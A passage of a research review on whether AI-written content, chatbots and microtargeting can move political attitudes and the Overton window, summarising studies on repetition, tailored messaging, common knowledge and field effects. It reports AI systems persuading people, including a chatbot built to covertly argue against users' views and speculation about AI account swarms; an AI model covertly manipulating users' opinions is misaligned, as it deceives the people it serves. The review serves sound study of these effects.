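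These counts are good evidence against a wave of deepfakes, but much weaker evidence about AI as an editor or adviser, because fact-checkers don't count true posts that a chatbot has made more forceful. Chatbot use for news was also limited, at 7 per cent of people in a 2025 survey of 46 countries and territories. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns that the lack of catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

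Simon has since changed part of his argument. In 2025 he and Altay wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. By September 2026, AI had beaten professional canvassers, and in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) called persuasiveness "the 'easy' part". He still thinks getting someone's attention is hard and shifting a view they already hold is harder.

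He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is useful, but about half to three-quarters of the cost remains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also accepts the experimental results but sees no evidence of comparable effects outside them, a question covered in a later section.

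### Whether votes reveal anything about norms

Most of this evidence concerns votes and attitudes, which can stay the same while the window moves. For example, a study of voting would have missed the effect of publishing the survey in the invented town. The Twitter study has the same limitation, because it didn't measure what users thought other Americans believed or would tolerate.

The formula also leaves out people's influence on one another, so it can't capture cascades like those in the threshold model, where one person speaking up can lead many others to do the same, or none.

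Sceptics can answer that nobody has shown AI accounts setting off such a cascade in real politics, and that a fake crowd, like a fake article, needs people's attention to have any effect. People may also learn what is acceptable mainly from politicians and events, which a later section considers. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but the advertising studies can't show whether AI content shifts norms, because they didn't measure norms.

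A propaganda campaign can also affect norms without persuading its audience. Eady and colleagues note that foreign interference may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction. Simon and Altay describe a well-documented tendency for people to think that media sways others more easily than it sways them. Someone who reads that bots are persuading millions of people might therefore overestimate how common the opinions they promote have become, even if the bots have persuaded hardly anyone.

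### Small shifts in close contests

Another objection is that a small effect can decide a close election, a point Coppock and colleagues make about their own results. In 2016, Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 percentage points. About 0.39 per cent of voters switching from Trump to Clinton would have reversed that result, since each switch narrows the gap by two votes.

But even this would require a campaign to hold AI conversations with about 13 per cent of the state's voters, if three in every 100 conversations changed a vote and the opposing campaign did nothing. Clinton would also have needed to win several other states. A narrow victory could still shift the window if winning makes the winner's positions more respectable, but AI would then have contributed only indirectly, through the election.

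### Chatbots that people seek out

The attention argument is weakest for chatbots, because their users start the conversation. Someone who asks about a ballot measure is already interested and will probably read the answer. Political groups have noticed this. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them.

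A small operation can reach a large audience through chatbots without having many readers of its own. The Ballot Brief, for example, is an election guide website that one man built with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent.

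Even so, the number of people who ask limits the site's reach. If the 8 per cent of American adults who used chatbots for information about the midterms all used ChatGPT and asked one question each, and it cited the site as often as it did in the tests, just under 2 per cent of adults would get an answer that drew on the site. If they asked many questions, the share would be at most 8 per cent. The tests didn't measure whether the citations changed anyone's mind.

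Most everyday questions are also much shorter than the conversations in the experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the largest experiment, says it is unclear whether people would hold such long, information-heavy discussions outside a study. Campaigns can start conversations themselves, but they still have to compete for attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes some campaigns that are experimenting with AI text messages.

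Simon and Altay doubt that people will trust chatbots enough for these conversations to transform their politics. They expect users to dismiss a chatbot that contradicts them, as many conspiracy theorists already dismiss Wikipedia. That prediction looks too strong, given how many believers changed their minds in the conspiracy experiments. Those participants were, however, paid to stay and listen.

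They also compare AI companions with romantic partners, who have years of each other's attention and usually trust each other. Couples tend to share political views, but mostly because people choose partners who already agree with them, and there is little evidence that partners change each other's views through argument. The comparison is less reassuring about the Overton window than about votes, because living with someone who holds an opinion could make it seem tolerable even if it remains unpersuasive.

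## Does repeated exposure make a position more acceptable?

If living with someone who holds an opinion can make that opinion seem tolerable, seeing it on a phone every day might do the same. AI makes such repetition easy to produce. In experiments, people come to like a repeated name, believe a repeated claim and judge a repeated misdeed less harshly. Repeated messages might also gradually change attitudes in a way that no single message could, although researchers have struggled to test this. Some of these effects are more relevant to acceptability than others.

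### Liking

People often like something more simply because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this effect influences votes. Participants paged through 40 editions of a newspaper from an invented country while tracking five share prices. The headlines had nothing to do with this task, but nearly all named the same politician, Smith for some participants and Jones for others. Participants then chose one of the two as the country's leader.

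| Tone of the headlines | Participants | Share who voted for the more frequent name |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive | 88 | 82% |
| Negative | 89 | 42% (could be chance) |
| Balanced | 144 | 63% |
| Balanced, with the other name never appearing | 143 | 69% |

These effects are large, but participants knew nothing else about either candidate. Pfister and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people who followed a politician on Twitter for a month felt warmer towards the politician but didn't vote differently. Liking a name also has little to do with tolerating a position. Positions outside the window often appear in coverage that condemns them, and the name that appeared more often had no advantage when the headlines were negative.

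### Belief

Repeated statements also seem truer, an effect known as illusory truth. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes the first demonstration, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate trivia statements over several sessions. People gave repeated statements higher truth ratings than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put the average effect at about half a standard deviation.

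Firm prior views offer little protection against the effect of repetition. PsyPost's *Repetition boosts belief in false climate claims even for climate science advocates* describes experiments in which even the people most alarmed by climate change found climate-sceptic claims more believable if they had seen them before. They still sided with climate science overall.

A political position is a claim about what should happen, and people may not treat it as true or false. Repetition made opinions seem truer when participants had sorted them by topic on first reading. When participants had instead identified them as opinions, the effect disappeared, and repeated non-political opinions even seemed less true.

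Illusory truth is therefore more likely to help a position indirectly, by making the factual claims behind it more credible. Someone who reads twenty times that a car ban ruined the shops in a nearby city may turn against a ban in their own. Their attitude would have changed, but they wouldn't have learned which opinions their neighbours will tolerate.

### Moral judgement

Repetition can soften moral judgements, which are closely related to judgements of acceptability. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, who rated a misdeed as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it. Repetition seems to work by dulling people's feelings, because the effect disappeared when Effron told participants to judge by reason and not emotion.

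Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested the effect of repetition in daily life. For 15 days they texted 607 Americans five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing. The headlines included eight false stories, such as one about a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the behavior in these stories and eight new ones was on a 100-point scale. The repeated misdeeds averaged 79.4, compared with 80.9 for the new ones. Participants were also slightly less angry about the repeated misdeeds and thought them slightly less unusual.

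The lower rating for unusualness is a small shift in a perceived norm, since it concerns what people think others do. But it accounted for only about 0.25 points of the softening, compared with about 1 point for reduced anger, and Effron's earlier experiments gave only mixed support to this explanation.

More repetition lowered the rating further, but the effect of each additional view shrank quickly. Each doubling of the number of views lowered the rating by about 0.55 points, so going from one view to 16 lowered it by about 2.2. At that rate, a drop of 10 points would take roughly 270,000 views. The formula is unreliable that far beyond the data, but it suggests that repetition alone will not make something shocking acceptable.

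The research most relevant to the Overton window is about speech. *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2019) found that people thought it less unethical to publish and share a fake headline if they had seen it before, even when it was labelled false and they didn't believe it. They were also more likely to share it. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) confirmed that people judge repeated headlines less harshly, using a larger and more recent set of false headlines. So familiarity can make people think a claim is more acceptable to say without making them believe it. But these studies measured participants' own judgements, and participants may think other people are as strict as before.

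### Repetition with other people's reactions

In ordinary life, people usually hear about a scandal from several sources and see how others react to it. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, argue that this kind of repetition dulls people's feelings about a misdeed but also signals that the misdeed is notorious, which makes them judge it more harshly.

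In most of the experiments in *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, repeated exposure to misdeeds made people, on balance, judge them less harshly. The supplement describes one experiment with 1,003 British participants in which each repetition came from a different news outlet. Ratings of how unethical the misdeeds were fell from 70.5 to 68.7. In another, with 807 participants, each repetition came from a different social media user, and ratings fell from 75.7 to 72.6. The effect was no weaker when participants imagined that friends and colleagues would see their ratings on social media. This matters for the Overton window because people might have softened in private while staying strict in public.

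Repetition no longer made participants judge a misdeed more leniently when Brady and Effron showed them more than a million negative reactions to it, though repetition still dulled their feelings. If political positions work the same way, outrage can keep a widely repeated position outside the window. A swarm of AI accounts might then do more to make a position acceptable by mentioning it casually than by provoking a fight about it, but none of these experiments tested casual or approving reactions.

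### Whether attitude change lasts and builds up

Persuasion can add up only if some of each message's effect survives until the next. Suppose each message shifts an attitude by *e* points and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next message. The shift stops growing when the amount that fades between messages equals the amount each one adds. Just after each message, it then stands at

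*e*/(1 − *r*)

With messages worth 1 point each, the result depends almost entirely on how much survives:

| Share that survives until the next message | Shift after 1 message | After 4 messages | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 1.9 points | 2 points |
| 90% | 1 point | 3.4 points | 10 points |

Baum and colleagues ran three experiments to measure how long the effects of partisan news last. The first began in 2017 with 7,393 Americans. Some read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, some an MSNBC article in favour, and some an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved attitudes against legalisation by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.22 two weeks later. The apparent growth could be due to chance, and the participants in this comparison had chosen another article to read in between. The MSNBC article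 had no detectable effect.

The other two experiments, in 2021, concerned breaking up large technology companies. Participants saw articles or a video once, answered questions, and answered them again a week later. An MSNBC video led viewers to name 0.49 more companies they would break up, on average, and about half of that effect remained after a week. The effect of two MSNBC articles showed no sign of fading, while the effect of two Fox articles had almost vanished. Earlier findings also vary. Baum and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of newspaper opinion pieces fell by about half over ten days and then held for up to a month, and several in which the effects of adverts and policy information faded quickly.

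The 2017 experiment also tested whether two articles worked better than one. It found no reliable evidence that they did, but it had too few readers to have much chance of detecting a difference. Each combination of first and second article had at most 148 readers, so the estimated effect of two Fox articles ranged from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. Even if the second article added as much as the first, an experiment would need between 11,028 and 33,083 people to detect this, depending on how many combinations it included.

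A second article probably shifts opinion less than the first. Baum and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second exposure to partisan news polarised people further, but by less than the first, and another in which repetition had no added effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reaches the opposite conclusion, that repeated exposure to online content with the same bias can keep shifting opinions and voting preferences. Baum and colleagues' results are too imprecise to rule this out.

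Effects of AI conversations seem to last at least as long as those of news articles. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that the drop in conspiracy belief had not faded two months after the conversation. In the *Levers* experiments on British political issues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The difference may arise because a former believer in a conspiracy theory hears little more about it, whereas someone with a new opinion on immigration soon hears arguments against it.

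With 40 per cent of each shift surviving for a month, monthly conversations that each moved someone by 10 points would eventually leave them about 17 points from where they started just after each conversation, and about 7 points just before the next. This assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely once the person has heard the main arguments. Both studies followed people after a single conversation. An eight-week chatbot experiment, covered in a later section, comes closer to regular use.

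### Extreme proposals and moderate ones

Repetition might also help a position by changing what people compare it with. In the popular version of Overton's idea, an outrageous proposal makes a lesser one look moderate. Gabor Simonovits tested this in *Centrist by Comparison* (2017) with six survey experiments on American policy issues. All respondents saw two mainstream policies, one moderately liberal and one moderately conservative. Some also saw a much more extreme policy on one side, and in the last study some saw extreme policies on both sides. Respondents ranked the policies and rated how liberal or conservative each one was.

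Simonovits found that showing people an extreme policy made the mainstream policy on the same side look closer to the centre and increased support for it. He found no evidence that respondents' own positions on the issues had moved. In a hypothetical version of the experiment, everyone compares minimum wages of $10 and $15, and half of them also see a proposal for $30. A centrist who sees the $30 proposal might switch to $15 because it now seems closer to what they already wanted, not because they have become more liberal.

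This is the best evidence that content can affect politics even if it persuades nobody. It doesn't show that the window moves, because a policy that looks more central isn't necessarily safer to defend, and the extreme policy may not have become any more acceptable. Respondents also saw the extreme policy just before they answered, with nobody ridiculing it. In a real debate, the other side can propose something extreme too, which would shift perceptions back.

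Research on social movements is less encouraging about extreme demands. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about one activist group and then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics.

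When the first animal rights group used radical tactics, blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more, and supported it more (by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments). Support for the moderate group did not rise when the first group had a radical aim, ending all human consumption of animals. Participants supported a group with that aim far less than one with moderate aims (2.5 compared with 4.5 on the study's scale).

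This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to move the window with extreme proposals, because proposals are aims, not tactics. The two studies may differ because Simonovits asked people to compare policies along a single line, where a distant option changes the apparent position of the others, while participants judging an organisation may care more about how it behaves. AI can generate extreme demands in any quantity, but its posts can't carry out physical tactics such as blocking a road, so the findings on tactics are a poor guide to the effects of AI content.

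Timing may also matter. Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about one straight after the other. With a longer gap, people might have lumped the groups together and thought worse of both. AI content that people see over months would be more like the case with the longer gap.

### Fatigue, resistance and backlash

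Repetition can also tire or annoy people. Even the mere exposure effect reverses for some kinds of material after 30 or more presentations, according to Pfister and colleagues. People may also resist persuasive messages if they feel that someone is telling them what to think, a response psychologists call reactance.

*How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (Skurka and Keating, 2024) reports an experiment that showed people campaign adverts about distracted driving over nearly two weeks and varied how many they saw each day. Compared with control messages, the adverts made people think more about the subject and increased reactance, but did not change attitudes or cause more fatigue. Anger rose steadily as people saw more of them. Few people defend texting while driving, so attitudes may have had little room to improve.

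Pillai and colleagues found that repetition reduced participants' anger about a misdeed, but people who see the same campaign advert every day may be angry at the campaign itself. If that explanation is right, a position is more likely to become familiar through news and casual remarks than through appeals to support it.

Repetition can also push groups in opposite directions. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* summarises a 2023 experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and hard to follow, and became less likely to support climate policies. Repetition increased support among people who trusted scientific authority. These changes would move the two groups' windows further apart, but an average across both groups could hide them.

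Extreme arguments can backfire too. *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by Yaffe, Kochav and Lifshin on attitudes to prostitution. Participants read articles that contained the same facts, including psychological harms, but reached different conclusions. One article said prostitution should be legal because it lets women earn easy money, and a more extreme one said it should be legal because men enjoy it. In the first experiment, with 231 people, the easy-money article lowered approval of prostitution and the extreme one had no reliable effect. In the second, with 103 Israelis, the extreme article lowered approval.

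The results are inconsistent and the samples are small, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. The articles also paired an extreme position with a deliberately bad reason for it, and a good argument for the same position might have worked differently. But the experiments do suggest that opponents could hurt a position by running AI accounts that defend it in an absurd or offensive way.

### An experiment that could settle the question

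None of these studies repeated a political position for months and then asked people what others would tolerate. An experiment that did so could use a browser extension to add AI-written posts to volunteers' social media feeds for six months, with a random choice of four kinds:

- arguments for an unpopular position
- posts that mention the same position in passing, as if it were ordinary
- arguments for a much more extreme version of it
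- posts about something else, for comparison

Every month, researchers would measure participants' attitudes, their perceived norms and what they felt able to say in public. They would also invite participants to post about the issue and record who did. The surveys would have to continue after the posts stopped to test whether any changes lasted.

If the passing mentions changed people's answers about what others think or will tolerate, but not their own views, familiarity would be moving the window without persuasion. If only the arguments had an effect, repetition would be ordinary persuasion spread over time. If the extreme posts made the original position safer to defend, the popular version of Overton's idea would finally have direct support.

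The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in total, to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five. In the first experiment by Baum and colleagues, 39 per cent of participants had dropped out by the third survey, two weeks after the start. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 10,500 people to end up with 6,400, and more people would probably drop out over six months.

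Assigning individuals at random would also miss any change that depends on people hearing one another. To detect it, researchers would have to randomly assign whole communities, such as local discussion groups, so that members who became more willing to speak could influence the rest. Members of the same community aren't independent of each other, so the study would need many communities rather than a few very large ones.

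## Does tailoring messages to individuals add to their effect?

A campaign that sends everybody the same message will give many people arguments that don't suit them. AI lets it write a different message for each voter cheaply. Experiments have had conflicting results on whether this helps, partly because they don't all compare tailored messages with the same alternative. Tailoring also poses a problem for shifting the Overton window, because a message that only one person sees can change that person's attitude but doesn't show them what their neighbours have heard.

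### From personal data to a matching message

In microtargeting, a campaign first works out what someone is like, either from recorded facts such as age and party membership or from their behaviour online. It then chooses or writes a message to suit them.

Computers are fairly good at the first step, inferring people's traits from their online activity. Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion* describes a study of 58,000 volunteers in which a model predicted gender, political affiliation and sexual orientation from the roughly 170 Facebook pages each person had liked. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) cite research in which a computer needed only 300 likes to judge someone's personality more accurately than their spouse could.

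For the second step, a campaign can pick from adverts it already has or assemble new ones. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a method that splits a message into components and changes each one to suit the recipient. If a leaflet about the car ban had five possible openings, five arguments and five endorsements, the campaign could produce 125 versions. A language model can instead write the whole message from a few facts about the reader. Javaid's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that campaigns taught bots to sound like a candidate and send voters personalised texts before the 2026 American midterms.

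### Shopping adverts and Cambridge Analytica

Much of microtargeting's reputation comes from consumer advertising. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reports three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. Adverts that matched people's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or untailored adverts. These gains are relative, so if 10 people in 10,000 bought something after seeing an untailored advert, a 50 per cent gain would raise that to 15.

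Critics objected that people were not randomly assigned to the different adverts. Facebook's software selects who within an audience sees an advert, favouring those it predicts will respond. If it showed one advert to people who were more likely to buy anyway, some of the difference in sales would come from who saw the adverts rather than how well the adverts matched them, even in a sample of millions. Scientific American adds that changing someone's politics is much harder than selling them a new shampoo.

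The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made bolder claims. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it had moved voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The firm worked on Trump's campaign and on others in 68 countries, and shut down in 2018 after several governments began investigations. Simchon and colleagues think its impact is hard to establish and its claims were most likely exaggerated.

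### Picking the best advert for each group

Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues tested political targeting more carefully in 2022. MIT News' *Study* describes their work. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video adverts about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They then used software to work out from the responses which adverts worked best on whom. In the second phase, more than 5,000 other people saw basic information, a random advert, the advert that had done best overall, or the one the software picked for them.

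The tailored advert was about 70 per cent more persuasive than the best single advert. For example, if the best single advert moved people by 3 points, the tailored one would move them by about 5. On immigration, the advantage was more than twofold, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro-targeting*. But matching on one characteristic, such as party affiliation, worked as well as matching on several. The study therefore supports sending different adverts to Democrats and Republicans more than it supports building a detailed profile of each voter.

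The researchers also tried choosing a different issue for each person, but this worked no better than showing everyone one well-tested advert on a single issue. This finding matters less for the Overton window than for elections, because a campaign to make one position respectable has to argue for that position whatever the audience.

### Messages that GPT-4 writes for one reader

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write the messages from scratch. Their 8,587 American participants supplied ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word argument that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of these facts. Others read a generic argument, an argument tailored to the wrong facts, or nothing. The table shows each effect in percentage points,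 compared with reading nothing.

| Issue | Generic message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Tailoring gave no overall advantage, and on China and NATO the generic message did significantly better. Using nine facts worked no better than using one. Tailoring seemed to suit older readers better, since the tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than they persuaded younger people.

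Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments for a policy may persuade everybody. GPT-4's output may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may have reduced each group to a stereotype based on its most common opinion. A Democrat who works on a farm might find a message aimed at "Democrats" or "farmers" slightly off-putting. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested one model with one set of instructions and expect other experiments to find advantages to tailoring.

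Evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than non-personalised ones. However, Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

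### Personality matching and live debates

Simchon and colleagues tested whether political adverts work better when they match the reader's openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for novelty. They scored both people and adverts for openness, in standard deviations from the average, and defined mismatch as the gap between the two scores. For example, a person one standard deviation above average who saw an advert one standard deviation below average had a mismatch of 2.

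For real Facebook adverts, each extra unit of mismatch between advert and reader lowered ratings of persuasiveness by 0.07 to 0.08 on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT rewrote adverts for more or less open readers, the drop was 0.03, less than half as large. With the older GPT-3, it was 0.01, which could be chance.

The researchers estimate that eliminating a typical mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. This estimate is too high because it counts as persuaded anyone whose rating of an advert rises above the midpoint, and people can call an advert persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charity appeals in which an AI's conversational style changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations. *The persuasiveness of political targeting* (Chu, 2025) found that Dutch voters thought adverts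 on issues they cared about were more interesting and persuasive, but seeing one did not directly win their vote.

The strongest result in favour of AI tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Half the opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time (1.81/2.81).

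The 81 per cent combines the effect of tailoring with the difference between a machine and a person. Without the information, GPT-4 already had odds 22 per cent higher than the human opponents, though that gap could be chance. Tailoring multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.49 (1.81/1.22). This is a sizeable gain, but it comes from 150 debates in each condition and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Human debaters did no better when they had the information.

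The format also differed from reading a campaign text, because participants had to spend ten minutes arguing against their opponent. The researchers assigned sides at random, and in every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Form of tailoring | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
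| Tappin and colleagues | Software picks a tested advert | Best single advert | 70% more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 writes a message from personal facts | Generic GPT-4 message | No gain |
| Simchon and colleagues | ChatGPT rewrites adverts to suit a trait | Adverts that suit the trait less well | Slightly higher ratings |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 debates with personal facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds about 49% higher |

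How well tailored messages seem to work can depend on what they are compared with. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, correctly tailored messages beat no message by 4.8 points and wrongly tailored messages by 1.7, but they trailed generic messages by 1.4. The last two differences could be due to chance. Even so, a researcher who compared only correctly and wrongly tailored messages might credit tailoring with a gain when the wrongly tailored ones had done badly. Simchon and colleagues' studies have this weakness because they did not test a generic advert.

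The data that Tappin and colleagues used probably explain why they found a benefit. Their choice of comparison doesn't, since testing tailoring against the best of many adverts made a benefit harder to find. Their software used data on how thousands of people had responded to each advert, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what would appeal to, say, a religious woman of 60. People are bad at guessing this too. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

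More intimate data may not solve this. Hackenburg told the Oxford Internet Institute that campaigns already have most of the facts he tested, and he doubted that personality estimates or browsing histories would add much. Records of who changed their mind would be more useful, but they are hard to get because a campaign, unlike a shop that can track its sales, rarely learns whether it persuaded someone.

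Conversation might also make tailoring more useful, as Hackenburg and Margetts expected, because the AI can respond to a person's objections. But *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that personalisation had only a small effect in the *Levers* experiments, which also used conversations. This may be because a chatbot without any personal data still learns what someone thinks as they talk. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it would in a longer exchange.

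Tailoring seems to add something when a campaign has tested its messages on similar people, and little when a model works from a list of facts about the recipient. The evidence on AI is still thin. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly used personalisation. GPT-4 and ChatGPT have also improved a great deal since these experiments, so a current model might make better guesses about people. But AI can persuade without tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals across different levels of personalisation.

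### Private messages and common knowledge

Even perfect tailoring might not shift the Overton window much. Like the leaflet in the invented town, a chatbot that talks to each resident privately could win support for the car ban and still leave the ban's supporters thinking they are in a minority.

The chatbot could instead tell each resident the true level of support. A resident who believed it would no longer feel outnumbered, but she might still keep quiet because, as far as she knows, her neighbours haven't seen the figure and still think that anyone who defends the ban is in the minority. If the chair of a public meeting reads the figure aloud, everyone there hears it and sees everyone else hear it. The figure is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

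Tailoring makes it harder for a message to become common knowledge. Someone who sees a television advert can assume that many others have seen it too, but someone who receives a personalised text can't tell who else got one or what theirs said.

In 2013, a researcher working with UNESCO compared private and public messages in a field experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people. The message was a 57-minute audio soap opera in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent. The village loudspeaker broadcast it, but hills kept the sound from some homes. The researcher invited randomly selected households within range to listen together next to the town hall. Randomly selected households out of range received the programme on a CD, and the staff who delivered it hid any sign that other households had one too.

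Interviewers surveyed 340 people over the next few days. The table compares people invited to the meeting with those who got the CD.

| What the survey measured | Difference for the meeting group |
|---|---|
| Thinks the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | 0.65 standard deviations higher |
| Says such violence happens in the village | About 0.35 standard deviations higher (borderline significance) |
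| Would teach a child that men and women share housework equally | 16 percentage points higher |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | 20 percentage points higher |
| Signed a petition for a support group | 20 percentage points higher |
| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent | 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower |

The CD had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing. The loudspeaker alone changed what people believed and what they thought the community rejected, but its effects on their own attitudes and actions were less clear. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the meeting, so knowing that others would hear the programme may have mattered more than listening together.

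The script contained repeated statements that people in Quialana believed beating women was wrong. CD listeners heard these statements too, yet their view of what the community thought didn't detectably change. If that result holds elsewhere, a chatbot that privately tells each user that most people agree may have less effect than a single public announcement.

The experiment covered one small village, with so few people that it could have missed a modest effect of the CD. The hills, rather than random assignment, determined who could hear the loudspeaker. Households on either side of the boundary had similar recorded characteristics, and the results were similar among homes close to the town hall, but the two areas could still differ in other ways. A recording also can't answer objections, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that private conversations with AI change attitudes.

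Private persuasion can also become public if people talk about it. Scientific American describes a Facebook experiment with 61 million people in which messages encouraging users to vote had a larger effect by spreading between users than directly. A popular chatbot might work somewhat like the loudspeaker if its users knew that everyone who asked about the car ban got the same answer. Users have less reason to assume this the more the chatbot tailors its answers.

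### Separate windows for separate groups

The opposite worry is that tailoring will give each group its own Overton window. Gilbert + Tobin quote a German development agency's warning that microtargeting can polarise debate and create "online echo chambers". If rural voters hear only that a fuel tax is an attack on their way of life, and city voters hear only that opposing it is reckless, each group may come to see the other's position as unacceptable.

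Real campaigns so far appear to target voters less precisely than this. Chu tracked political adverts during the 2021 Dutch election by recording browser activity and asking voters to report what they saw on their phones. Voters did not necessarily receive adverts that matched their party or the issues they cared about. European data rules may partly explain this, and the study predates cheap AI text, so campaigns may target more finely now.

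Tailoring messages towards a single goal also shouldn't push groups far apart. If a campaign gives farmers an economic argument for the car ban and parents a safety argument, both groups move in the same direction. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages swayed different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. For groups to move apart, someone would have to argue for a different position in each group, or rival campaigns would have to reach different audiences.

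A group's window depends on common knowledge as much as a nation's does. Ten thousand farmers who each receive a private text about the fuel tax don't learn what other farmers will tolerate. They would learn more from a farming forum, where they can see each other's replies. Content that a whole community sees together, including posts by AI swarms that adapt to that community, is therefore more likely to give groups separate windows than messages written for one person.

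Private targeting could still help a group to form. Baiocco (2021) argues in *Benefits of Microtargeting To Free Speech And Democracy* that it helps small movements with unpopular or unknown views find supporters at low cost. For example, 200 people scattered across a country might each think they are alone in wanting to abolish prisons. A targeted invitation to an online group would not change their opinions, but if they all joined, each would see 199 others who agree. They could then say things to one another that they would not yet say at work.

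## Do laboratory results hold in ordinary use and in campaigns?

Researchers paid most participants in these persuasion experiments to read a text or hold a conversation. Outside a study, people mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics, and they ignore texts from campaigns. A few studies from 2025 and 2026, along with the American midterm elections of 2026, give some idea of how much of the laboratory effect remains in ordinary use and in campaigns.

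### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the canvassing studies, ran the closest test of everyday use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, as did the third, which then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

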